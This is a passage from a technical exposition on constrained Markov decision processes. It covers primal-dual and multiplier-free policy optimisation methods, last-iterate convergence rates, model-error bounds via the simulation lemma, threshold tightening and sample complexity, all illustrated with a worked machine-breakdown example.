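The proof resembles the one for dual descent, with a new ingredient because $\pi_t$ is no longer a best response. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy. The performance difference lemma, a standard identity, expresses the gap between the Lagrangian values of $\pi^*$ and $\pi_t$ as the average advantage of the actions that $\pi^*$ takes, over the states that $\pi^*$ visits. The update rule lets us rewrite each advantage as a logarithm of probabilities, so the gap becomes

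$$\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi^*}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}\big)+\log Z_t(s)\Big].$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, applied to the action probabilities in state $s$. The first two terms cancel between successive updates, as the squared multipliers did. The last term is small on average because it is bounded by how much the update improves the Lagrangian, and the sum of those improvements stays small while the multiplier changes slowly.

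Together with the bound on the multiplier, this gives a bound on the average reward minus a penalty for the average excess. The earlier result on one-sided penalties then implies that the average excess is small. Ding and colleagues also show that neither the reward nor the cost necessarily improves with each update, even though their multiplier-weighted combination does. They can eliminate the average excess by lowering the threshold by an amount of order $\epsilon$.

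On the machine, the individual policies of NPG-PD keep oscillating, though they don't jump between two extremes. The probability of running fast falls when the multiplier is above 2.028 and rises when it is below. The multiplier in turn rises when that probability is above $4/9$ and falls when it is below, so the pair circles the solution. With $\alpha=\eta=0.1$, a small circle takes about 490 updates, and each circle is about 4 percent wider than the last. Smaller steps slow this growth but can't reverse it. Lu and colleagues observed the same oscillation when they ran NPG-PD on a constrained choice between two actions with no changing state.

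### What a mixture guarantee means for one policy

The theorem covers an operator who stores the whole list of thousands of policies, draws one at random and follows it. This may be acceptable for a factory that draws separately for each of 1,000 machines, because the average broken share across the factory will be close to 0.2. But after a long run of dual descent, a single machine is assigned always-fast with probability 0.516, and it is then broken for 0.310 of its discounted time. Lu and colleagues add that storing every intermediate policy takes a lot of memory, which matters when each one is a neural network.

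Using only the last policy is worse, because its feasibility depends on the round in which dual descent stops. Picking the best policy from the list doesn't help much, because the only feasible one, always-slow, earns 0.917, about 21 percent less than the optimum. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, give robots as an example of systems that ultimately rely on a single learned policy, and argue that theory should therefore aim at last-iterate convergence.

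An operator with a small known model has another option, because every mixture has the same occupation measure as some stationary policy. Ding and colleagues use this fact in their proof, and the operator can find that stationary policy by averaging the occupation measures of the policies on the list. After 10,000 rounds of dual descent, the resulting policy is very close to running fast with probability $4/9$.

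The operator must average shares of time, not action probabilities. Computing the shares requires the transition model and a table of all states, and neither is available for a large system with a neural policy.

### Stopping the oscillation

The most common remedy is regularisation, which adds small terms to the Lagrangian so that both the policy and the price have a unique target. The entropy bonus described earlier, with weight $\tau$, favours policies that randomise. A second term, $\frac\mu2\lambda^2$, discourages high prices. With both terms, the primal-dual updates become

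$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)&\propto\pi_t(a\mid s)^{1-\alpha\tau}\exp\!\big(\alpha\,Q_t(s,a)\big),\\
\lambda_{t+1}&=\min\Big(\lambda_{\max},\ \max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\mu)\lambda_t+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_t)-d)\big)\Big).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the expected total priced reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, including future entropy bonuses. The exponent $1-\alpha\tau$ pulls the policy slightly towards equal probabilities at each update, and the factor $1-\eta\mu$ pulls the price towards zero. Tran and colleagues use updates of this form for finite-horizon problems, with one parameter in place of $\tau$ and $\mu$. They measure progress by the sum of the KL divergence from the regularised optimal policy and half the squared error of the price. Their analysis is based on showing that this sum contracts.

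On the machine, $\tau=\mu=0.01$ is enough to make the policy converge. With the same step sizes as before, each circle is now more than a third smaller than the last.

It settles in a slightly wrong place. The price stops changing when $J_c(\pi)-d=\mu\lambda$, so the final policy exceeds the limit by $\mu$ times the price. For the machine this gives a cost of 0.220 instead of 0.2. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, regularise only the multiplier and show what this does to the problem. Eliminating the multiplier leaves a quadratic penalty on the excess, which in the notation used here is

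$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\mu}\sum_i\max\big(J_i(\pi)-d_i,\,0\big)^2.$$

This penalty is almost zero for a small excess, so the best policy always exceeds a limit that would otherwise reduce its reward. The designer can compensate by lowering the threshold.

The entropy bonus causes a separate error. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2021) proves that the bonus lowers the best reward by at most $\tau\log|A|$ in normalised terms. The bonus changes nothing by itself in the machine example, because the threshold alone determines how often the operator should run it fast.

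Smaller values of $\tau$ and $\mu$ reduce these errors but slow convergence. With $\tau=\mu=0.001$, the machine's excess cost falls to about 0.002, but each circle is less than 1 percent smaller than the last. Even with the best equal step sizes for each case, reducing the bias tenfold takes about a hundred times as many updates.

Entropy also helps dual descent converge, because the best response then changes gradually with the multiplier instead of jumping. For the machine with $\tau=0.1$ and $\eta=1$, each round removes about 16 percent of the remaining error in the multiplier once that error is small. With $\tau=0.001$, the best response changes so sharply that the multiplier overshoots and keeps oscillating unless $\eta$ is below about 0.12. The quadratic term alone would not make dual descent converge, since the best responses would still be always-fast or always-slow.

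Ying and colleagues turn this into a method with two loops. The inner loop approximates the regularised best response by natural policy gradient steps. At the largest permitted step size, each step sets the action probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$ and shrinks the error by a constant factor. The outer loop updates the multipliers by accelerated gradient descent, which carries over part of the previous update. An error of $\delta$ in the dual value leads to a policy error of order $\sqrt\delta$, so the method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ steps for the regularised problem. For the original problem, $\tau$ has to shrink with $\epsilon$, which raises the count to order $1/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) also combines acceleration with both kinds of regularisation, and reports a complexity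 of order $1/\epsilon$.

With only one constraint, the outer loop can be much simpler. If the multiplier is too low, the best response violates the constraint, so each round can discard half of the interval of possible multipliers. This doesn't work with several constraints, because there is no single interval to halve. The earlier bound for the machine put the multiplier between 0 and 17, and 20 halvings narrow this to an interval of less than 0.00002. Ying and colleagues prove that bisection with entropy regularization takes on the order of $\log^2(1/\epsilon)$ steps.

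### How fast the final policy converges

Two other results from 2023 also concern the final policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, by Ding, Wei and colleagues, regularises the policy and the multiplier together. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence*, by Gladin, Lavrik-Karmazin and colleagues, uses two loops. The table gives the number of policy gradient evaluations needed for an error of order $\epsilon$ in both reward and constraints, omitting logarithmic factors from the polynomial rates. All entries are for finite models with exact gradients. The entries for the two 2023 papers follow the comparison by Lu and colleagues.

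| Method | Order of evaluations | Constraints | Coverage assumed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, accelerated | $1/\epsilon^2$ | several | yes | two loops |
| Ying and colleagues, bisection | $\log^2(1/\epsilon)$ | one | yes | two loops |
| Ding, Wei and colleagues, first method | $1/\epsilon^6$ | one | yes | projection onto a restricted set of action probabilities |
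| Ding, Wei and colleagues, second method | $\log(1/\epsilon)$ | one | yes | constants may be unbounded |
| Gladin and colleagues | $\log(1/\epsilon)$ | several | yes | two loops; only for very small $\epsilon$ |
| Lu and colleagues, two loops | $1/\epsilon^2$ | several | no | inner problem solved accurately |
| Lu and colleagues, single loop | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | several | no | a good initial policy |

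With $\epsilon=0.01$ and constants ignored, $1/\epsilon^2$ is ten thousand, $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ is ten million and $1/\epsilon^6$ is a trillion. The logarithmic rates look far better, but the conditions in the last column make them hard to rely on when there are several constraints.

The coverage assumption requires every policy to spend at least some fixed share of time $\kappa>0$ in every state. This holds automatically if the process can start in any state, and Lu and colleagues use that stricter condition as their definition. The machine always starts out working, so it fails the stricter condition. But even the always-slow policy spends 0.083 of the time in the broken state, so the weaker condition holds with $\kappa=0.083$.

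Larger problems often satisfy neither version. For example, a robot that starts each run at its charging station may never enter certain rooms under some policies. Starting the calculation from random states would restore coverage, but in a CMDP it would also change the answer.

The assumption can also hide a dependence on problem size. In the analysis by Ying and colleagues, the constant that limits the step size for the prices is proportional to $1/\kappa$. With a million states, $\kappa$ is at most one millionth, because the shares of time add up to one. Lu and colleagues prove the corresponding smoothness result with a constant that depends on the number of constraints, $\tau$ and the discount factor, but not on $\kappa$. If their proof holds up, a fixed starting state is no longer an obstacle to last-iterate convergence.

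Their two-loop method updates the multipliers with plain gradient steps. The quadratic term makes errors from the inner loop decay geometrically instead of accumulating, which improves the proven rate from $1/\epsilon^4$ to $1/\epsilon^2$ without the acceleration that Ying and colleagues use.

The single-loop method takes one policy step per multiplier update. It works because the multiplier changes slowly, so the regularised best response also changes slowly and the policy can stay close to it. This argument gives a rate of $1/\epsilon^5$ from any initial policy. If the algorithm first solves the problem accurately at the initial multiplier, the policy stays in a region where each step roughly squares its error, and the rate improves to $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$. Taking $K$ policy steps per multiplier update gives $1/\epsilon^{2+3/2^K}$, so three steps reduce the exponent to 2.375.

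Lu and colleagues also compared the single-loop method with five earlier last-iterate methods on small finite problems, choosing each method's settings by grid search. The single-loop method approached zero loss and zero violation fastest, without oscillating. They have not yet tested it on large control tasks.

For large problems, the policy has to be a function of a limited number of features instead of a table. NPG-PD then keeps its $1/\sqrt T$ rate, but the limited set of policies adds an error that further updates do not remove. The corresponding last-iterate result of Lu and colleagues keeps the $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ rate but requires the features to represent the values $Q$ with an error of order $\epsilon^4$, or about $10^{-8}$ for $\epsilon=0.01$. Few realistic features will achieve this. Last-iterate results for learners that must explore an unknown model, including later work by Müller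 and colleagues, belong with the other guarantees for learning.

### A method without multipliers

Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), which Xu and colleagues published in 2021, uses no multipliers. At each update, the algorithm checks whether the current policy meets the constraints within a small tolerance. If it does, the algorithm takes a policy gradient step to increase the reward. If it doesn't, the algorithm takes a step to reduce the violation of one constraint and ignores the reward.

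We can apply this rule to the machine with natural policy gradient steps of size 0.1 and no tolerance. Near the limit, a reward step raises the odds of running fast by about 6 percent and a cost step lowers them by about 3 percent. The probability of running fast climbs or falls until it reaches $4/9$ and then stays between 0.437 and 0.459, while the cost stays between 0.198 and 0.203. The policy does not circle, because the rule has no multiplier that accumulates past violations and keeps pushing the cost down after the policy has become feasible. The policy never quite settles, though, and narrowing the range requires smaller steps.

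This behaviour on a problem with one decision and one constraint doesn't prove anything about larger problems. According to Ying and colleagues, CRPO converges at a rate similar to NPG-PD's, of order $1/\sqrt T$. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* describes CRPO as attractive for safe training because it reacts as soon as a policy breaks a limit, but notes that its convergence proof depends on a careful choice of the tolerance.

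## What happens when the model is slightly wrong?

In a discounted problem, a small change in the transition probabilities changes the expected cost of any fixed policy only a little. The optimal policy of a slightly wrong model can still exceed the cost limit under the true dynamics, because its expected cost in the model usually equals the limit, with no margin for error. The controller can create a margin by solving the model with a lower limit, provided the Slater gap is large enough.

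Suppose the operator believes that the machine breaks with probability 0.5 when it runs fast, but the true probability is 0.6. The estimate for slow running, 0.1, is correct. The operator computes the plug-in policy, the one that is optimal for the estimated model, and runs the machine fast with probability $4/9$. The true breakdown probability per working step is then $\tfrac49\times0.6+\tfrac59\times0.1=0.322$, and the true cost is

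$$\frac{0.9\times0.322}{1+0.9\times0.322}=0.225,$$

which exceeds the threshold of 0.2 by 0.025.

The policy earns 1.120, less than the 1.156 that the operator expects. But no feasible policy for the true machine earns more than 1.084, so lost reward alone would make the plug-in policy look better than the optimum. Tercan and Ozay avoid this problem by measuring regret with two numbers, the excess cost $\delta$ and the shortfall in reward compared with the best policy for a limit raised by $\delta$. For the plug-in policy these are 0.025 and zero, since it happens to be optimal for a limit of 0.225.

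### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds the difference between a policy's expected costs in two models. Let $P$ be the true transition model and $\hat P$ the estimated one, and let the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. Fix a policy $\pi$, and let $\hat V(s)$ be its expected discounted cost from state $s$ in the estimated model, not multiplied by the normalizing factor $1-\gamma$.

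Imagine a run that uses the true probabilities for the first $t$ transitions and the estimated ones afterwards. With $t=0$ its expected cost is the model's prediction, and as $t$ grows it approaches the true cost. Raising $t$ by one changes a single transition, and everything after that transition costs $\hat V$ of the state it leads to. Adding up these changes over all $t$ and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives an exact formula:

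$$J_c(\pi)-\hat J_c(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,\hat V(s').$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ is the policy's occupation measure in the true model. The inner sum is the error in one predicted transition, measured by its effect on future cost. To bound it, we use the total-variation distance

$$\mathrm{TV}(s,a)=\frac12\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big|,$$

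which is the amount of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. Moving that much probability changes the average of $\hat V$ by at most $\mathrm{TV}(s,a)$ times the range of $\hat V$. Since $\hat V$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$,

$$\big|J_c(\pi)-\hat J_c(\pi)\big|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\mathrm{TV}(s,a).$$

The sum is the average transition error, weighted by how often the policy visits each state-action pair, so errors in pairs it never visits do not count. The factor $\gamma$ appears because a wrong transition affects costs only from the next step on. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ covers the worst case, where one wrong transition changes the cost of every later step from 0 to 1. It is 10 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 1,000 when $\gamma$ is 0.999.

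The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also follows the true dynamics. If the true and estimated models swap roles, the weights come from the estimated model, so the operator can compute them. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses these weights, with a constant twice as large.

For the machine, the estimated model differs from the true one only for the fast action, by a total-variation distance of 0.1. A uniform bound applies that distance to every state and action, which gives $9\times0.1=0.9$. Under the estimated model, the plug-in policy runs the machine fast 35.6% of the time, so the visit-weighted bound is $9\times0.356\times0.1\approx0.32$. The actual error is only 0.025.

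The exact formula explains most of this difference. In the estimated model, the plug-in policy's expected future cost is 2 from a working machine and 2.8 from a broken one, so a breakdown that the model fails to predict adds only 0.8 to the future cost, whereas the lemma allows for 10. The true share of time spent running fast is 0.345, so the formula gives $0.9\times0.345\times0.1\times0.8=0.025$.

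### What a loose bound is good for

Part of the looseness comes from the standard proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets the model misplace the same amount of probability at every step, forever. The total soon exceeds all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the two distributions of the current state instead. If the total-variation error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the overlap survives each step. In the normalised units used here, the cost error is then at most

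$$\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon},$$

which never exceeds 1. The table compares the two bounds with the machine's actual error when the operator solves the estimated model for each discount factor.

| Discount factor | Standard uniform bound | Lobel and Parr | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.908 | 0.023 |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 0.990 | 0.023 |

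Costs lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 carries no information. Lobel and Parr's bound is the best possible given only $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$. They prove this with a two-state process in which each state always leads to itself. The wrong model adds a small probability of moving from one state to the other, but not back.

A comparable machine might have a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of failing beyond repair, which the model leaves out. With a discount factor of 0.999, the machine would spend half of its discounted time broken, although the model is wrong by only 0.001 at each step. The ordinary machine is repaired after one step, so the resulting error hardly depends on the horizon. A bound that covers both machines has to allow for the larger error.

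Such bounds are still useful for proving convergence, because they go to zero with the model error and hold for every policy, including one that the operator has not yet computed. They also give a model accuracy that is guaranteed to be sufficient, which is the starting point for counting samples. The "Constrained Simulation Lemma" in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (2021) gives such an accuracy for rewards and costs together. To predict both within $\epsilon$, it requires a transition error of order $(\epsilon/(|S|\,T\,G))^2$, where $T$ is the horizon and $G$ bounds the totals over $T$ steps. Because of the square, a tenfold smaller tolerance requires a hundredfold smaller transition error, whereas the bound derived above requires a tenfold smaller one.

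A direct calculation is a much better way to certify one particular policy. An operator who knows that the fast breakdown probability is at most 0.6 can evaluate the plug-in policy at 0.6 and conclude that its cost is at most 0.225. A later section covers the separate problem of planning against every model in such a range.

### Tightening the threshold

The operator can make the policy feasible by solving the estimated model with a threshold of $d-e$ instead of $d$, where $e$ bounds the error in predicted cost. Saldi used the same device against errors from a grid. Let $\hat\pi$ be the resulting policy. Its true cost is at most its predicted cost plus $e$, so

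$$J_c(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \hat J_c(\hat\pi)+e\ \le\ (d-e)+e=d.$$

To bound the loss of reward, let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy for the true model. Its true cost is at most $d$, so its predicted cost is at most $d+e$. Write $\hat v(d)$ for the best reward in the estimated model at threshold $d$. The predicted reward of $\pi^*$ is then at most $\hat v(d+e)$, while that of $\hat\pi$ is $\hat v(d-e)$. Since $\hat v$ is concave, the difference between these is at most $2e\hat\lambda$, where $\hat\lambda$ is an optimal multiplier of the tightened problem. If the model predicts the rewards of both policies to within $e_r$, then

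$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2e_r+2e\hat\lambda.$$

The second term is absent in an ordinary MDP. Lobel and Parr prove that, in this case, optimising in the wrong model loses at most twice the prediction error. Their proof uses the fact that $\hat\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi^*$ in the estimated model. This can fail in a CMDP, because $\pi^*$ may exceed the tightened threshold in the estimated model.

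The Slater gap $\xi$ bounds the multiplier. Some policy has a true cost of at most $d-\xi$. If the model also predicts that policy's cost to within $e$, the policy meets the tightened threshold with a margin of at least $\xi-2e$. By the bound on multipliers derived earlier, with $R$ for the range of the rewards,

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2e_r+\frac{2eR}{\xi-2e}\qquad\text{if } e<\xi/2.$$

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) prove a result of this form for a model estimated from samples in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. Their result has extra terms because they solve the model only approximately. They too need accurate costs for three policies: the computed one, the true optimum and the safest one.

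Suppose the machine's operator knows that the cost error is at most 0.025 and lowers the threshold to 0.175. The new policy runs fast with probability 0.339. If the true breakdown probability is 0.6, the policy's cost is 0.195, so it is feasible. It earns 1.078, only 0.007 less than the best feasible policy, although the theorem guarantees only that the loss is below about 0.16. If the original estimate of 0.5 was right, tightening the threshold lowers the reward from 1.156 to 1.105, a loss equal to the multiplier of 2.028 times 0.025.

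Tightening the threshold only works if the error bound is reasonably sharp. The estimated model's Slater gap is 0.117, so the threshold can fall by no more than that. Subtracting the visit-weighted bound of 0.32 would make the threshold negative. With the uniform bound, the total-variation error would have to be below 0.013 for the tightened problem to be feasible.

A small Slater gap makes the loss larger. Suppose an idle policy earns nothing and costs 0.01 less than the limit, while a good policy earns 1 and costs exactly the limit. If the model overestimates the good policy's cost by 0.001, the good policy looks infeasible, and the operator must choose the idle policy about 9 percent of the time, losing about 9 percent of the reward. Vaswani and colleagues use the same effect to show that strict feasibility requires estimating costs more accurately than rewards, with an error tolerance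 proportional to the Slater gap. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) similarly sets the error tolerance for long-run averages at $\varepsilon\xi/128$ to lose at most $\varepsilon$ of reward with no violation.

If a small violation is acceptable, Vaswani and colleagues loosen the threshold slightly instead of tightening it. The true optimum then stays feasible in the estimated model even when the model overestimates its cost. Loosening also creates a margin that keeps the multiplier bounded without a Slater gap, so the gap matters only when no violation is allowed.

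### Problems with no margin

At a threshold of exactly $9/109=0.0826$, the machine's Slater gap is zero, and only always-slow is feasible. If the slow breakdown probability rises even slightly above 0.1, no policy is feasible, so the best constrained reward becomes undefined rather than falling gradually from 0.917.

While a slight overestimate of the probability leaves the operator with no feasible policy, a slight underestimate can produce a policy that breaks the limit. Suppose the true probability is 0.1 but the operator's estimate is 0.09. The optimal policy for the estimated model runs fast with probability 0.024, and its true cost is 0.090, which is over the limit.

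*Stability Analysis of an Integrated Multistage Stochastic Programming and Markov Decision Process* (2025) gives an even smaller example with a single parameter $\xi$, which is not the Slater gap here. The feasible set is the single point 1 at $\xi=1$ and the interval from $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ to 1 at $\xi=1+\varepsilon$. Just below $\xi=1$, the same formula gives an empty set. The paper concludes that the feasible set can change abruptly unless a uniform margin exists.

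*A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows that without the Slater condition, no method can ensure zero violation, however much finite data it has. The proof uses CMDPs without rewards, where the only task is to meet the constraint. In each of many states, a hidden yes-or-no parameter determines the safe choice, and only one policy is right in every state. To find that policy, a learner has to identify every parameter correctly, which a finite data set can't guarantee.

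### Stable values and unstable policies

Researchers studied these questions before answers were usually stated as sample counts. In *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, Altman and Shwartz (1991) examined how small changes in the transition matrix and immediate costs affect optimal values and policies. They used one generic linear program to cover discounted, average and finite-horizon problems. They did this partly to understand the performance of adaptive policies, which estimate the model while controlling the process.

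Altman and Gaitsgory established their stability conditions for the discounted problem with any structure of closed groups of states, and for the average-cost problem in which the states form a single recurrent group. They call a problem singular if its optimal value and policy jump.

A two-mode machine shows how a jump can arise when the average-cost problem has more than one closed group. The machine costs nothing per step in the good mode and 1 per step in the bad mode. In the model, a machine in the good mode stays there forever, so its long-run average cost is zero. Suppose the real machine switches mode with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, in either direction. In the long run it spends half its time in the bad mode, whether $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 or 0.000001. Its average cost is therefore one half for any such $\varepsilon$, however small, but zero when $\varepsilon$ is exactly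 zero. The discounted cost has no such jump. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.000001$, it is about 0.000009, since a switch is unlikely to happen early enough to matter.

The optimal policy may not change smoothly even when the optimal value does. Zadorojniy and Shwartz prove that a policy's costs depend continuously on its action probabilities. They cut off the discounted sum after enough steps, which leaves a polynomial in those probabilities. But they warn that if we change an optimal policy slightly, the new policy need not be optimal for the costs it now achieves, and a better policy may be far from it.

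Adding a third speed to the machine shows such a jump. "Medium" earns 1.5 and breaks the machine with probability 0.3, which puts it exactly on the line between slow and fast. If its breakdown probability is really 0.299, the optimal policy runs medium with probability 0.893 and slow otherwise. If it is 0.301, the optimal policy runs fast with probability $4/9$ and slow otherwise. The optimal reward changes only from 1.157 to 1.156.

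The jump does little harm in this case. An operator who plans for 0.299 and gets 0.301 exceeds the limit by 0.001. Two very different policies can have nearly the same rewards and costs, so the resemblance between a model's optimal policy and the true one is a poor test of the model.

Zadorojniy and Shwartz's guarantee that only the randomisation needs adjusting does not apply to this example, because their proof requires the matrix of the linear program to stay fixed, and that matrix includes the transition probabilities. Tercan and Ozay say that others have studied continuity and stability, but that numerical methods for measuring the resulting loss of performance are still lacking.

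### Why optimisation finds optimistic errors

The simulation lemma gives the same bound whether the model underestimates or overestimates an action's risk, but the two errors affect the optimised policy differently. The optimiser compares policies by their predicted rewards and costs. When the model underestimates an action's risk, the action's predicted cost is too low for the reward it earns, so the optimal policy for the model uses it more. When the model overestimates the risk, the policy uses the action less, and the error has less effect on the true cost.

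For example, suppose the true probability of a breakdown when running fast is 0.5, and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. With an estimate of 0.4, the operator runs fast with probability 0.593, and the true cost is 0.233. With an estimate of 0.6, the operator runs fast with probability 0.356, and the true cost is 0.179. The model predicts a cost of exactly 0.2 in both cases. Although the estimate is right on average, the true cost averages 0.206, which is above the limit.

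More choices make the effect stronger. Suppose the machine has 20 fast settings, all of which earn 2 and break it with probability 0.5, and the operator tests each one 100 times. Most of the estimates will be within about 0.05 of the truth. But the optimiser uses the setting with the lowest estimate, typically around 0.41, and runs it with probability 0.58. The true cost is then about 0.230. Each estimate is unbiased, and the error comes from selecting the lowest one.

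This selection also complicates the proofs. Standard statistical bounds apply to a policy fixed before the data arrive, such as the true optimum. The computed policy depends on the same data that the operator uses to evaluate it, so Vaswani and colleagues need a separate argument. They run dual descent on the estimated model and round the multipliers to a finite grid. Each multiplier setting defines an unconstrained MDP, so the grid limits how many of these MDPs can occur. They also add small random amounts to the rewards, so that in every state of each MDP, one action is very probably better than the others by a clear margin. They can then bound the prediction error for the optimal policies of all these MDPs together, and therefore for the mixture that the algorithm returns.

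### When is a model accurate enough?

The transfer result gives a usable definition. For a given threshold and a tolerated loss of reward $\kappa$, a model is accurate enough if it predicts costs to within $e$ and rewards to within $e_r$ for the computed policy, the true optimum and the safest policy, with

$$e<\frac{\xi}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2e_r+2e\hat\lambda\ \le\ \kappa.$$

The operator then solves the model with the threshold lowered by $e$. Whether the model is accurate enough for this depends on the task. A model that is good enough for a limit of 0.2 may be useless for a limit of 0.09, where the machine's Slater gap is only 0.007.

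With $\kappa=0.1$ and the multiplier of 2.028, a direct calculation for the machine allows an error of nearly 0.06 in the fast breakdown probability. The uniform simulation lemma, with a reward range of 2, allows an error of only about 0.0014. Both answers are valid, but the second might lead the operator to collect far more data than the task needs.

The definition requires accurate totals under a few policies, but not accuracy in every transition probability. The simulation lemma in *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) similarly requires the model to be accurate only for the policy under evaluation. Feasibility alone requires only that the model not underestimate the computed policy's cost by more than $e$, since overestimates can only reduce reward.

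A low average error on past data does not establish any of this. If the machine ran slow for 99 percent of the working steps in the operator's records, an error of 0.1 for the fast action adds only 0.001 to the average error. The plug-in policy runs fast in 44 percent of working steps, so its average error is 0.044. The operator can reduce the selection problem by checking the computed policy on data that were not used to choose it, but those data must include enough fast running to estimate how often the machine really breaks.

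## How many samples make a finite model accurate enough?

The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error. If small violations of the limits are allowed, learning a CMDP takes about as many samples as learning an ordinary MDP. If no violation is allowed, the worst-case number also grows with the inverse square of the Slater gap.

These results assume finitely many states and actions and a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any chosen state and action. The learner can therefore sample a rare state without having to reach it first or take risks along the way. But the guarantees cover only the simulator's probabilities. If the simulated machine breaks with probability 0.5 at fast speed and the real one breaks with probability 0.6, more samples only give a more precise estimate of 0.5.

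The plug-in method draws $N$ samples for every state-action pair, $N|S||A|$ in all. It uses the observed frequencies of the next states as the transition probabilities and solves the resulting CMDP as if it were the true one.

### One unknown probability

Suppose the operator knows everything about the machine except how often it breaks when it runs fast. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the frequency $\hat p$ observed in $n$ independent trials is far from the true probability $p$:

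$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\hat p-p|\ge e\big)\ \le\ 2\exp(-2ne^2).$$

The right-hand side is 0.05 when $n=\ln(40)/(2e^2)$. Estimating the probability to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence therefore takes 185 fast steps, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes 18,445. The inequality somewhat overestimates the number needed because it holds for every $p$ and $n$. For $p=0.5$, the normal approximation gives about 96 and 9,600 steps.

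Raising the confidence takes few extra samples by comparison, because the number required depends on the confidence level only through a logarithm. Going from 95 to 99 percent confidence increases the 185 steps to 265. Estimating 1,000 different probabilities to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence that all the estimates are that accurate at once, takes 530 trials for each.

Two calculations in the previous section guaranteed a loss of reward of at most 0.1. The direct one allowed an error of nearly 0.06 in this probability, which takes a little over 500 fast steps to achieve. The uniform simulation lemma allowed an error of only 0.0014, which takes about 940,000.

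However, no number of samples makes the plain plug-in policy reliably feasible. It leaves no margin for error, so it exceeds the limit whenever the estimate is too low, which happens about half the time. More samples only make the violation smaller. For example, if the estimate is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.51, the policy exceeds the limit by 0.003.

### Two standards of success

Researchers therefore use two definitions of success. Under both, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the samples, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ must earn at least $J_r^*-\epsilon$ and satisfy the constraint. Relaxed feasibility allows a small violation, $J_c(\hat\pi)\le d+\epsilon$, while strict feasibility requires $J_c(\hat\pi)\le d$.

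The papers below measure errors in unnormalised totals. The bounds here use normalised totals, in which rewards, costs and the Slater gap $\xi$ lie between 0 and 1. They omit logarithmic factors unless a logarithm is shown explicitly.

### Estimating the whole model

*Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) gives an explicit sample count for relaxed feasibility with a finite horizon $H$. The plug-in method returns no policy if the estimated CMDP is infeasible.

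The algorithm therefore puts a confidence interval around every estimated probability. It then chooses a policy and a transition model within those intervals that together give the highest predicted reward while meeting the limits. The search remains a linear program if its unknowns are the probabilities that each transition $(s,a,s')$ occurs at each step, because the intervals then become linear inequalities. The true model very probably lies within the intervals, in which case some pair is feasible. But the chosen model may underestimate the policy's costs, so the policy can exceed a limit by up to $\epsilon$.

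With $m$ constraints and average reward and cost per step, the required number of samples is

$$\frac{256\,|S|^2|A|\,H}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{12(m+2)|S||A|H}{\delta}.$$

The theorem covers only errors below $2/(9\sqrt{H|S|})$. The number of constraints appears only inside the logarithm, for the same reason that estimating 1,000 probabilities took only about three times as many trials per probability as estimating one. For 20 states, 5 actions and a horizon of 10, going from one constraint to ten adds about 10 percent to the number of samples.

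The factor $|S|^2$ is a bigger problem. One factor of $|S|$ is unavoidable because the learner has to sample every state. The other comes from estimating the whole distribution over next states for each state-action pair, which takes a number of samples proportional to $|S|$. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues estimate the whole distribution because their proof has to cover every policy at once. In an ordinary MDP, Bellman's equation characterises the optimal policy and makes a smaller sample count possible, but the equation does not hold for a CMDP.

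*A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) gives a related bound for learning without a generative model. The bound depends on how many next states each action can lead to, which may be far fewer than $|S|$.

### Removing the extra factor

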